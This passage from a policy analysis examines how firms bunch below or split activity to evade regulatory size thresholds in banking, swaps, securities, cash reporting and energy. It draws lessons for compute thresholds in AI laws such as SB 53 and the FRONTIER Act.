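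Bunching can also hurt a bank's customers. In 1995, regulators began giving banks with less than $250 million in assets a lighter review under the Community Reinvestment Act, which is meant to ensure that banks lend in poorer neighborhoods. Cespedes found that banks bunching below that threshold slowed their property and business lending and rejected more applications for the loans the law was meant to encourage. Other banks did not appear to make up the difference. For Dodd-Frank, Alvero and colleagues estimate a much smaller effect on the wider economy, equivalent to a 0.02% tax on the output of firms that depend on bank loans.

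How easily a firm can avoid a rule also depends on when regulators measure its size. The stress-test rule used average assets over four quarters, the debit card rule used year-end assets, and the consumer bureau generally used the lowest of four consecutive quarters. Suppose a bank had $10.4 billion in assets for three quarters and $9.9 billion at the end of December. Its average would be about $10.3 billion, so it would have to run the stress test, but it would avoid the other two rules by falling below $10 billion for one quarter.

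### Raising the threshold

In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply such rules to banks with at least $100 billion. The Fed then set thresholds at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion, each of which added fewer new duties than the old one had.

The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compares banks' sizes before and after this change. Before it, about 75% of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Afterwards, banks bunched less below $50 billion and grew past it about twice as often. But they began to bunch below $100 billion, many at around $90 billion, and to a lesser extent below $250 billion. Crossing $100 billion brings a bank under stress tests run by the Fed and new liquidity rules, while crossing $250 billion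 mostly tightens rules that already apply. That may explain why more banks stay just below $100 billion than just below $250 billion.

The new steps did not stop banks from growing. Five crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, and pandemic deposits and inflation were enlarging banks' balance sheets at the time.

Fewer banks stayed just below $50 billion because the rules no longer applied at that size. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how risky the newly exempt banks were, and one of them failed in 2023.

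### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed on March 10, 2023. It was well past the $100 billion threshold, but some of the duties that came with that size had not yet taken effect.

Averaging caused part of the delay. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure explains that a bank entered the $100 billion class only when its average assets exceeded that amount. Suppose a bank reports $60 billion, $80 billion, $100 billion, $120 billion and $140 billion in successive quarters. Its assets pass $100 billion in the fourth quarter, but its four-quarter average is only $90 billion then and reaches $110 billion in the fifth. Averaging prevents a bank from avoiding the class by shrinking for a day, but the faster a bank grows, the larger it is when its average crosses the threshold.

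SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, but long transition periods delayed the stricter rules. The stress-test rules applied from January 1 of the second calendar year after a bank crossed the threshold, which for SVB was January 2023. The Fed tested banks of this class only in even-numbered years, so SVB's first test would have come in 2024, the year after it failed.

The table compares the rules that applied to SVB with those the Federal Reserve says the bank would have faced without the 2018 law and the changes that followed.

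| Duty | Under the earlier rules | Under the rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2020, then every year | 2024, then every two years |
| Stress tests by the bank itself | Twice a year | None required after 2018 |
| Internal liquidity stress tests | Monthly | Quarterly, from July 2022 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full | Reduced version due in late 2023 |
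| Unrealized losses on securities available for sale | Reduce capital | Bank could leave them out |

The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the money likely to leave during a 30-day crisis. By the Fed's estimate, SVB would have fallen 9% short of the full requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. But it would have passed the reduced version, with a ratio of about 103%. Applying the reduced version without delay would therefore not have exposed the shortfall, so the weaker standard mattered as well as the waiting period.

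The Fed also assigned supervisors by size. In July 2018, it raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision program from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Planned supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank grew rapidly. After the bank moved to the large-bank program in 2021, its supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20. The team needed time to learn about the bank and did not issue its first ratings until August 2022. The Fed's inspector general concluded that the Fed had handled the transfer poorly (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

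Thresholds were only part of the cause of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In its review, the Fed blames the bank's directors and managers first, and says supervisors were too slow to make the bank fix problems they had already found. The Fed also acknowledges that if the earlier rules had stayed in place, the bank might have limited its size or foreign business to avoid them.

### Thresholds that rise with the economy

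Regulators have continued to raise thresholds since SVB failed. In November 2025, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation raised the asset threshold above which a bank must have an independent audit from $500 million to $1 billion, and tied it to inflation. In September 2026, the bank regulators let more community banks go 18 months between examinations (Federal Reserve, *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks*, 2026).

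Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wants larger changes. In January 2026, she suggested adjusting thresholds by nominal GDP, which reflects economic growth and inflation. Banking Dive reported that two House Republicans had proposed a similar plan the same day. Catching up with growth since the last update would raise the Fed's large-bank thresholds by 41.8%, according to *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. The $100 billion threshold would become about $142 billion, and the $250 billion threshold about $355 billion. Synchrony and Flagstar would no longer count as large banks.

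*Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) reported a Senate version of the indexing bill in September. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October that the Fed planned to let banks grow larger before tougher standards applied. On December 1, Bowman told Congress that the Fed was still developing a proposal to adjust the dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The $250 billion figure is in a statute, so only Congress can change it.

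Bowman argues that a fixed threshold gradually catches banks that have not become riskier or grown relative to the economy, and says some thresholds have not changed in 40 years. Zywicki's *Regulatory Tripwires* (2026) adds that poorly chosen thresholds create "compliance cliffs" and can replace careful thinking about risk. But the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* points out that a simple size test is objective and hard to manipulate.

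Indexing a threshold adjusts it for gradual changes in the economy, but it doesn't help regulators keep up with a bank that triples in size within two years. Firms also still have an incentive to stay just below the threshold, because their obligations jump when they cross it.

### Swap dealers and their foreign subsidiaries

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a floating one. Dodd-Frank required firms that deal in swaps to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), with an exemption for small dealers. The CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018) set the exemption at $8 billion of dealing over the previous 12 months. This amount is notional, meaning it is the sum on which the payments are calculated, which is usually far larger than the payments themselves.

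The exemption was due to fall from $8 billion to $3 billion at the end of 2019. The CFTC kept it at $8 billion because dealer rules already covered about 98% of swap transactions at that level, according to Mondaq's *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission Adopts Permanent $8 Billion Swap Dealer*.

A firm can't stay under the CFTC's $8 billion threshold for registering as a swap dealer by dividing its dealing among subsidiaries. Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC Adopts Permanent $8 Billion Swap Dealer De Minimis Threshold* describes the aggregation rule, which requires a firm to add to its own total the dealing of every affiliate that has not registered. If two sister companies each deal in $5 billion of swaps a year, each must count $10 billion, which puts both over the threshold. If one registers, the other counts only its own $5 billion and can stay exempt. A group can therefore choose which of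 its companies registers, but it cannot leave more than $8 billion of dealing outside the rules.

The rule worked less well abroad. Under 2013 CFTC guidance, a foreign subsidiary had to count all its dealing if its American parent guaranteed its swaps. Without a guarantee, it could leave out most swaps with foreign customers, and many American rules on clearing and trading didn't apply to those swaps. Large American banks responded by removing the guarantees from their foreign subsidiaries' contracts. The subsidiaries kept the same owners and could keep serving the same customers. Many of them still had to register because they also dealt with Americans, so the banks benefited mainly by avoiding the trading rules on their foreign business.

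The CFTC had used guarantees as a sign that a subsidiary's losses could reach the United States. But a parent may cover those losses even when it has no legal duty to. In late 2007, for example, Citigroup took on about $49 billion in assets from investment vehicles it had sponsored, to prevent their collapse.

In 2016, the CFTC adopted a better test for its collateral rules, covering foreign subsidiaries that an American parent included in its consolidated accounts, with or without a guarantee. A bank can delete a guarantee from a contract fairly easily, but to remove a subsidiary from its accounts it normally has to give up control of it. That October, the CFTC proposed using the same test for the registration threshold.

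The CFTC withdrew that proposal in 2020 and chose a narrower test for significant foreign subsidiaries of American groups with more than $50 billion in assets. The new test exempted subsidiaries that the Fed already supervised as part of a bank holding company. This avoided duplicate supervision, but it also exempted many of the banks that had caused the problem by removing guarantees. The CFTC had found a good way to cover subsidiaries without guarantees, but applied it to only some of its rules.

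### Facebook and the limit of 500 shareholders

Since 1964, American law has made companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish audited accounts once they have enough shareholders, even if their shares do not trade on an exchange. Until 2012, the threshold was 500 "holders of record" for a company with more than $10 million in assets. A holder of record is a person or institution named on the company's list of shareholders, so a broker that holds shares in its own name for 3,000 customers counts as one holder.

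In January 2011, Goldman Sachs and the Russian investment firm Digital Sky Technologies invested $500 million in Facebook, which was still private. Goldman also planned a vehicle through which its clients could invest up to $1.5 billion more. The reported minimum was $2 million per client, so the vehicle could have had as many as 750 investors. That many would have passed the threshold by themselves, but they would have appeared as a single shareholder on Facebook's list.

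The SEC already had a look-through rule for such cases. A company must count the people behind a holding if it knows, or has reason to know, that the form of ownership is used "primarily to circumvent" the registration requirement. The word "primarily" makes the rule hard to enforce. Goldman could have argued that its vehicle existed mainly to give clients access to a popular company and to spare Facebook dealing with hundreds of separate investors.

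No court tested this argument in the Facebook deal. Goldman feared that heavy press coverage of the offering would breach a separate ban on advertising private share sales, so it excluded its American clients. Its foreign clients invested $1 billion. Facebook said it expected to pass 500 holders in 2011 anyway and would start publishing accounts by the end of April 2012. It filed to go public in February 2012, so the vehicle probably did little to delay disclosure.

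Congress raised the threshold in April 2012. A company now must register when it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not "accredited" investors, a category for wealthy people and institutions. Most employees who received their shares as pay do not count. Congress also told the SEC to study whether it needed more power to enforce the look-through rule, and SEC staff concluded that it did not.

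The higher threshold gave growing companies less reason to use such vehicles, but it also let them have many more investors before they had to publish anything. Congress didn't change how investors are counted, so a company can still have well over 2,000 without registering if many of them invest through vehicles and the SEC cannot show that the main purpose was to avoid registration.

### Cash deposits and the crime of structuring

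American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, which uses the reports to find tax evasion and money laundering. A customer with $27,000 in cash might try to avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000. Banks must add up all the cash transactions they know a customer made on the same day, so the customer would need to spread the deposits over several days or banks.

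In 1986, Congress made it a crime to divide a transaction in order to evade the $10,000 reporting requirement, even if the money is legal. This is called structuring. Banks must also report suspicious activity involving $5,000 or more, including deposits that look structured, so a customer who keeps each deposit just under $10,000 may still be reported.

The Supreme Court weakened the law in January 1994 in *Ratzlaf v. United States*. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 in blackjack losses and brought $100,000 in cash toward the debt. The casino told him it would have to report any cash payment over $10,000, then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to several banks. He bought a cashier's check for slightly less than $10,000 at each one.

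At the time, the statute punished only people who broke the law "willfully". The justices held, five to four, that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reporting rule and tried to avoid it.

Congress removed the willfulness requirement for structuring that September. Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant knew about the reports and meant to evade them, but they no longer have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. This made the law much easier to enforce while still protecting someone who deposits $9,000 because that is what their shop earned.

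The protection was weaker in practice because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could seize money it suspected people of structuring without convicting anyone. In 2013, it took about $35,000 from a Michigan grocer who made frequent deposits because his insurance covered no more than $10,000 in cash. The IRS later returned the money. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for taxes found that the owners had earned the money legally in about nine in ten of the seizures it sampled. Congress responded in 2019 by limiting these seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was structured to hide another crime.

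The low threshold has also produced a very large number of reports. Congress did not tie it to inflation, and $10,000 in 1970, when the reporting law passed, would be more than $80,000 today. Banks and other businesses filed over 20 million cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year, most of them presumably about ordinary transactions.

### GE Capital and MetLife

Dodd-Frank also let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, designate a non-bank company as systemically important if its failure could threaten the financial system. The company would then come under Fed supervision and stricter rules.

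The council used numbers only to decide which companies to examine. If a company had at least $50 billion in assets and met one of five other tests, such as having $20 billion in debt, the council studied it in detail before voting. It designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and General Electric's lending business, GE Capital.

The council designated GE Capital in July 2013, and in April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. By June 2016, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term borrowing, so the council removed the designation. Investors had also been pressing General Electric to shrink its lending arm, so regulation was not the only motive. But the company had to reduce the risks that had led to its designation, which is a good result for a regulator even if it no longer oversees the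 firm.

The council made its final decision to designate MetLife in December 2014, after studying the company for about 17 months. MetLife challenged the designation in court, and a federal judge overturned it in March 2016, mainly because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to run into serious trouble, as its own guidance had committed it to do, and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2018.

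The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no company designated under this power. It changed its guidance in 2019 to require an analysis of costs and of the likelihood of distress, then removed both requirements in 2023.

A company would find it hard to escape oversight by staying just below a threshold when the final decision depends on a detailed study of its business. But such a study takes a long time, and a well-funded company can challenge every step of the reasoning. MetLife won its challenge without having to shrink, though it had already announced plans to separate much of its American retail business, partly because of the regulatory burden.

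### Who does the counting

Regulators in most of these cases could rely on figures that someone outside the firm had recorded or checked. Large banks file quarterly reports on their assets, and independent auditors examine their yearly accounts. Every swap has a second party, and Dodd-Frank requires firms to report swaps to central databases. When a customer deposits cash, the bank counts it and files the report. Shareholder lists are the weakest of these records, because a company may not know who is behind an investment vehicle that holds its shares.

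Training compute mostly has no such outside record, apart from cloud providers' records of rented chips. If a developer owns its data centers, an auditor could check chip purchases and electricity bills, but these would show only the total for the site. The auditor would need the developer's internal logs to work out how much compute went into one model.

The lack of outside records also makes bunching much harder to detect. Economists could find it in banking because many banks report their assets every quarter, so a larger than expected number just below $10 billion stands out. There are too few large AI developers for a similar excess to stand out. If two or three of them deliberately stopped just short of a threshold, outsiders could not tell this from coincidence.

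## How energy regulators dealt with projects divided to stay under the line

American wind and solar developers have divided large power plants into smaller ones to stay under a size limit in the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA). Traditional utilities were reluctant to buy power from independent producers, so PURPA requires them to buy it from "qualifying facilities", which include solar and wind plants with a capacity of no more than 80 megawatts (MW).

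The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) writes the national rules, and the states apply them. The Ninth Circuit's *Solar Energy Industries Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023) explains that the utility need not pay more than its "avoided cost", which is what it would otherwise have spent to generate the same power or buy it elsewhere. The developer's main advantage is therefore a guaranteed buyer, which makes it much easier to borrow money. A 240 MW wind farm does not get this guarantee, so its developer has a reason to divide it into three separate 80 MW farms that do.

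These energy developers stay small to keep a benefit, whereas an AI firm would do so to avoid a duty. Either would lose money by crossing the line, but a limit on a benefit is easier to enforce. A plant larger than 1 MW has to file a form with FERC to qualify, and FERC can use the form to demand the information it needs. An AI developer that considers itself below SB 53's threshold files nothing. Utilities also have a strong reason to challenge a plant that looks too large, because they have to buy its power. An AI developer's rivals might want to report it, but they cannot see its training runs as easily as a utility can see a wind farm.

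### The one-mile rule

PURPA applies the 80 MW limit to a plant together with any others "located at the same site (as determined by the Commission)". In 1980, FERC decided that two plants were at the same site if they met three conditions:

1. They were within one mile of each other.
2. They used the same energy resource, such as wind.
3. They had the same owner.

If two plants met all three conditions, FERC added their capacities and compared the total with 80 MW. Otherwise, each plant had its own 80 MW limit. A solar plant beside a wind farm did not count toward the wind farm's total, and neither did a neighboring wind farm with an unrelated owner.

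FERC acknowledged that one mile was "essentially arbitrary", but it preferred a fixed distance because it thought a presumption that opponents could challenge would be "burdensome and confusing". With a fixed distance, developers knew before building whether their plants would qualify.

Energy developers also knew exactly how to divide a large project. A company could build two 80 MW wind farms 1.1 miles apart and connect both to the same substation. In 2012, opponents of two Wyoming wind farms, Pioneer Wind Park I and II, argued that FERC should count them together, but FERC refused to revoke their status. Stoel Rives' *Energy Law Alert*, a law firm's note on the case, says FERC treated the one-mile separation as a safe harbor, so evidence that plants farther apart were really one project made no difference.

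Some developers also disputed how to measure the mile. FERC's rule measured it from the generating equipment, which is easy for a plant with one generator but not for a wind farm with dozens of turbines. Greentech Media's *How Calculating FERC's 1-Mile Rule Could Affect Renewable Energy Projects* describes four Beaver Creek wind projects of about 80 MW each. Each shared a boundary with at least one of the others, and one company was to operate all four. The applicants wanted to measure from each project's "weighted geographic center", an average of its turbines' locations. By that method, two wind farms that are each three miles wide could count as three miles apart even if their nearest turbines were only a few hundred yards apart.

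### Order 872

In Order 872, FERC (2020) replaced the one-mile rule with three distance zones for plants that use the same energy resource and belong to the same owner or its affiliates. Plants one mile apart or less count as being at the same site unless FERC grants a waiver. Plants ten miles apart or more always count as being at separate sites. Between those distances, FERC presumes that the sites are separate, but an opponent can rebut this with evidence.

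Suppose one company owns two solar plants of 60 MW each, 120 MW in total.

| Distance between the plants | 1980 rule | Order 872 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 miles | Same site, so neither qualifies | Same site, so neither qualifies |
| 4 miles | Separate sites, so both qualify | Both qualify unless an opponent shows that they share a site |
| 12 miles | Separate sites, so both qualify | Separate sites, so both qualify |

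At four miles, the outcome depends on how the company built and runs the plants, which would make no difference at 12 miles. They might share a transformer and a control system, and the same contractor might have finished them four months apart. The utility can protest within 30 days after the company files its form, and must support its claims with documents such as contracts. If its initial case is good enough, the company has to answer it. The plants keep their status until FERC rules, normally within 90 days. If FERC decides that they share a site, their combined 120 MW is over the limit and both lose their status.

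If the plants were 40 MW each, they would qualify at any distance, because their total would be exactly 80 MW.

FERC measures the distance between two plants from their closest turbines, panels or inverters, because it worried that developers could manipulate a center point. It also let opponents protest without paying the previously required filing fee, which was $30,000 by the end of 2020.

Developers can still plan around the ten-mile line because it is a fixed distance. But building plants ten miles apart costs far more than building them just over one mile apart, because it often requires separate land and a longer or second grid connection. These expenses cancel much of what a company saves by planning the plants as one project.

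### The developers' objections

Solar companies said there was little evidence that anyone had abused the old rule. One of them, sPower, asked how a developer that obeyed a clear rule could be circumventing it. FERC conceded that the practice "may not be an everyday occurrence", but it had specific examples of plants spaced slightly more than a mile apart. sPower fairly objected to blaming developers who had broken no rule, but the old test let large plants receive a benefit that Congress meant for small ones.

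Developers had a better objection to FERC's list of evidence that plants are at the same site, because unrelated plants often share the features on it. The list includes common financing, the same maintenance company, the same customer and construction within 12 months of each other. North Carolina's justice department pointed out that a handful of firms operate and maintain close to half of the country's solar plants. Lenders often finance unrelated plants as a bundle, and several developers may build at once because prices are good. FERC kept these factors but said that no single one would normally decide a case. It also confirmed that plants with unrelated owners can never count as being at the same site, however much equipment they share.

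That made the definition of an affiliate more important. NorthWestern, a utility in Montana, complained that developers carefully arranged ownership so that their companies were not legally affiliates. FERC's definition already allowed it to treat two companies as affiliates, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if they were unlikely to bargain with each other at arm's length. SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act have no such clause. One could help with the earlier example of TrainCo, which licensed its models to SalesCo for $10 million a year although the models brought in $2 billion. A fee that low suggests that the two companies are not bargaining at arm's length.

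FERC estimated that the new paperwork would take eight hours per filing, while the Solar Energy Industries Association expected 90 to 120 hours a year. FERC's follow-up order that December, *Qualifying Facility Rates and Requirements* (2020), dropped a requirement that would have made plants continually monitor affiliates between one and ten miles away. Plants now update that information only when they have another reason to file. A plant with no affiliates has no extra work, so most of the burden falls on companies that own several plants close together.

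Existing plants keep their status under the old rule until they make a substantive change, such as a large enough change in ownership or a capacity increase of 5% or 1 MW, whichever is greater. Environmental groups warned that owners would put off improvements to avoid a new review. FERC replied that a plant with a substantive change is no longer the same plant. That is a reasonable legal answer, but an owner close to losing its guaranteed buyer would still have good reason to keep old equipment.

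### The court challenge

In September 2023, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a challenge to Order 872 by the solar association and several environmental groups. The challengers argued that a "site" is a place, so shared contracts and owners could not help define one. The court disagreed, reasoning that people would not normally say a zoo and a reservoir a mile apart were at the same site, but that the Central Park Zoo and the Central Park Reservoir are both in Central Park.

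The challengers also argued that the ten-mile line was arbitrary because FERC could have chosen five or seventeen. The court answered that a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is not unlawful just because 50 or 60 would work as well. An agency that needs a number may choose any reasonable one if it explains the choice.

The court ruled against FERC on a different point, holding that it had acted illegally by not assessing the order's environmental effects. But the court left the order in force while FERC corrected the mistake, because canceling it would have caused too much disruption.

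Two of the three judges relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. The site rule would probably still survive a new challenge, because PURPA expressly tells FERC to determine what counts as the same site. The third judge voted to uphold the rule on the statute's text alone.

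### Idaho's cut from 10 megawatts to 100 kilowatts

Idaho had faced the same problem a decade earlier with its own, lower threshold. FERC requires states to offer a standard price to plants of up to 100 kilowatts and lets them offer it to larger ones. Idaho's limit was once 1 MW, but its utilities commission raised it for wind farms to 10 average megawatts, measured over a month, according to an Idaho Supreme Court opinion published by Justia. A wind farm that produces a third of its maximum on average could therefore have 30 MW of turbines and still get the standard price. A developer could divide a 90 MW project into three such farms, and each would qualify.

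In November 2010, the state's utilities asked the commission to investigate. They complained that PURPA made them pay too much for electricity they didn't need, Utility Dive reported. At the end of the year, the commission temporarily cut the limit for wind and solar to 100 kW while it studied divided projects. It kept the lower limit in June 2011, according to Energy Policy Update's *Idaho restricts wind/solar* (2011). Larger projects could still sell their power but had to negotiate a price.

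This made division pointless, because the 90 MW wind farm would now have to be split into 900 separate projects to get the standard price. The commission also avoided having to decide which groups of wind farms were really a single project.

But the cut treated an independent 500 kW project the same as a piece of a 90 MW one. The Idaho Public Utilities Commission's *Final Order No. 34794* (2020) explains that the standard price exists so that the cost of negotiating a contract does not make the smallest plants uneconomic. To use invented numbers, a negotiation that cost $100,000 in legal and engineering fees would add about 0.1% to the price of a $90 million wind farm but 10% to the price of a $1 million project.

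The disadvantage grew in 2015, when the commission cut negotiated contracts from 20 years to two, Utility Dive reported. Projects under 100 kW kept the longer contracts. A 500 kW project with a 15-year loan would have a known price for only the first two years, and few banks would lend on those terms.

Idaho limited the damage by leaving the threshold at 10 average megawatts for other kinds of plant. This distinction makes sense because a developer can split turbines or solar panels into almost any number of groups but cannot easily divide a dam. Even so, the state stopped the abuse by taking the benefit away from nearly everyone who had used it. Order 872 takes more work to apply, but under it an independent 500 kW project could prove its independence, or more often would not have to.

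The equivalent of Idaho's cut in an AI law would be a much lower compute threshold. It would also make it pointless to divide training runs, but it would put the heavy duties on many small developers that had not divided theirs.

### Broadview Solar and the choice of quantity

Developers and utilities can disagree about the size of even a single plant. Broadview Solar planned a plant in Montana with 160 MW of solar panels and 50 MW of batteries. Solar panels produce direct current, which inverters convert to the alternating current that the grid uses. Broadview's inverters could deliver only about 80 MW to the grid.

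On a bright afternoon, the panels might produce 130 MW. The plant could send 80 MW to the grid, store the other 50 MW and sell it after sunset. It would never deliver more than 80 MW, but it would sell much more energy over a year than a plant with only 80 MW of panels. NorthWestern, which would have to buy the power, argued that the plant was twice the legal size.

PURPA limits a plant's "power production capacity" but doesn't specify where to measure it. FERC refused to certify Broadview in September 2020, then reversed itself in March 2021. *Broadview Appellate Victory Offers Strong Support for Renewables Projects* (2025), by Orrick, the law firm that argued Broadview's case, says FERC accepted the firm's argument that the limit applies to a plant's total output to the grid, not to the capacity of its components.

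NorthWestern and the Edison Electric Institute, a trade group for utilities, challenged FERC in court. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld FERC in 2023, relying on *Chevron*. After *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court set that judgment aside and told the appeals court to reconsider. The appeals court upheld FERC again in September 2025 by two votes to one, according to Steptoe's *DC Circuit Re-Affirms Its Broad View*. This time it gave FERC's view no special weight and concluded for itself that the best reading of the statute was to count the alternating current (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

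FERC and the courts took five years to settle what "production capacity" in the statute meant for one design of solar plant. Congress had told FERC to define a site but not capacity, so after *Loper Bright* the judges had to decide the term's meaning themselves. The same could happen with a federal AI law that covered models "trained using" a certain amount of computing power. If Congress did not give a regulator clear authority to define the phrase, courts might spend years deciding whether it included computing power used to generate synthetic data or for abandoned runs.

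As with Broadview, the choice could decide the outcome, as it did for the invented model in the earlier accounting example.

The choice of what to measure also determines what a firm can expand without getting closer to the threshold. Because PURPA's limit applies to output, a solar developer can add panels and batteries behind the same inverters. If an AI law counted only the final training run, a developer could spend much more on trial runs, synthetic data and a stronger teacher model. Measuring output makes sense for PURPA because the utility has to buy that output. Counting only the final run is harder to defend, because the other work can make the finished model more capable.

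### When small plants add up

A threshold can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces standards meant to prevent large blackouts. It is a private body under FERC's supervision, so it resembles FINRA and the self-regulatory organization that Thomas proposes for AI.

NERC's standards generally used to exempt wind and solar plants with a capacity of 75 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equal to megawatts for such plants) or less, or a grid connection below 100 kilovolts. This was reasonable when there were few of them, because the grid could easily withstand the loss of one small plant. But developers then built many more. Thirty 70-MVA plants have a combined capacity of 2,100 MVA, about as much as two large nuclear reactors, and the standards would have covered none of them.

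Wind, solar and battery plants can also fail together. They connect to the grid through inverters, and inverters with similar settings may shut down at the same time when a fault disturbs the grid. In August 2016, a California wildfire caused faults on several power lines, and nearly 1,200 MW of solar power dropped off the grid. An exemption applied to each plant separately doesn't account for this risk.

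NERC's remedy was a new category for inverter-based plants with a total capacity of at least 20 MVA and a connection of at least 60 kilovolts, according to *Closing a 16 Percent Gap in Grid Oversight* by MRO, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC. All thirty plants in the example would now be covered if their connections met the voltage minimum. FERC approved the change on June 27, 2024, according to WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Registration Initiative* (2025), and owners had until May 15, 2026 to register. pv magazine usa's *NERC Category 2 wake-up call* (2026) warned owners that the often-quoted penalties of a million dollars a day were real.

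The regulators had to lower the threshold. An anti-evasion clause would not have helped, because the owners had not arranged anything to avoid the standards. An aggregation rule based on ownership would have missed most of the problem, because many of the plants belonged to unrelated companies.

AI could produce a similar problem if dozens of unrelated developers built products on the same open model. Each product might be below the compute threshold, yet all could inherit the same security flaw. If regulators assessed one model at a time, they would treat each as a minor risk.

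NERC could lower its threshold with FERC's approval, without waiting for Congress. Even so, three and a half years passed between November 2022, when FERC ordered NERC to start registering these plants, and the May 2026 deadline. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2020, it would increase about 280-fold in that time.

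## Rules for closing gaps and moving the threshold

Legislators could write most of the remedies from finance and energy into an AI law, but current laws and bills contain only some of them. The table covers the two state laws, the EU's AI Act and the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July. Trahan's later revision of the FRONTIER Act may differ.

| Remedy | SB 53 and the amended RAISE | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
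|---|---|---|---|
| Adding affiliates' revenue or spending | Yes | No financial test | Yes, except perhaps direct owners |
| Adding training by unrelated firms | Probably not | Partly, through the one-third rule | Probably |
| Covering a company that buys a model | No | Yes, if it markets the model as its own | Only in emergency orders |
| Covering distilled models | No | Only by designation | Only in emergency orders |
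| Anti-evasion clause | No | No | No |
| Rebuttable presumption | No | Yes, above 10^25 | No |
| Designation | No | Yes | No |
| Combined triggers | Compute and revenue | Compute or designation | Compute, revenue and spending |
| Tiers of duties | Two | Two | Three |
| Registration | Large developers, in New York | Notification above 10^25 | Large developers |

### Aggregation and look-through rules

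An aggregation rule has to specify which quantities it combines across affiliates. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add up affiliates' revenue but not, expressly, their compute, so two subsidiaries of one parent could each do half of a model's training and argue that neither had used more than 10^26 operations. Counting operations used by the developer "or any affiliate" would close this gap.

A draft statute by Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, has a fuller rule for counting users. Its threshold is 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over 12 months. A developer must add up the users of "substantially similar offerings," including those of affiliates under common control. If a developer's chatbot had 15 million users and an affiliate sold a near copy to 12 million other people, the total would be 27 million, above the threshold. A coding tool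 with 12 million users might not be similar enough to count. The draft counts only people who start an authenticated session or connect through the developer's programming interface, so a company could lower its total by letting people chat without logging in.

A look-through rule disregards legal form. The FRONTIER Act contains a good one, but only for emergencies. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary can order the suspension of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and works with them on the suspended activity. It covers later models trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs. A lab therefore couldn't escape an order by selling the model to a new company or distilling it.

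Both methods would still work before an order. The bill defines a frontier developer by who trained the model, so a company that only buys a model has no duties for it. The government would at least learn of the sale, because a large developer must update its registration when it sells a frontier model. Congress could close most of this gap by moving the emergency wording into the bill's general definitions. Thomas would cover any entity "maintaining" a model above the compute threshold, which would also include a buyer.

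### Presumptions, designation and anti-evasion clauses

Companies usually have much better evidence than regulators do of how closely they work together, and a rebuttable presumption makes them produce it. For example, a law could presume that two companies are affiliates if one earns at least 80% of its revenue from the other and has given it an exclusive license. A startup with one large customer might fit that description too, but it could rebut the presumption by showing that it had looked for other customers and genuinely negotiated the price.

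Designation covers cases that the drafters did not foresee. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), contrasts the EU's power to designate smaller models with the high compute thresholds in American bills.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power cannot substitute for designation, because it applies only to frontier developers. If a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations proved very good at designing pathogens, the Secretary could not use this power against its developer. Officials would have to rely on other laws, such as export controls. The bill forbids them to use those laws to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but it does not give developers of smaller models this protection. A developer just below the threshold would avoid the bill's paperwork but would not get its hearings and time limits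 either.

None of these laws has an anti-evasion clause for coverage. Such a clause is hard to draft because it has to define the forbidden purpose. A clause that applied only when evasion was a company's sole purpose would catch almost nobody, since nearly every restructuring has some commercial reason. But one that applied whenever the threshold influenced a company's decision would catch a developer that simply chose to train a smaller model, which is not evasion, because the law is aimed at large models.

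### Combined triggers, tiers and registration

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover a developer that has trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It sets no revenue threshold, so it could cover a research lab with no customers.

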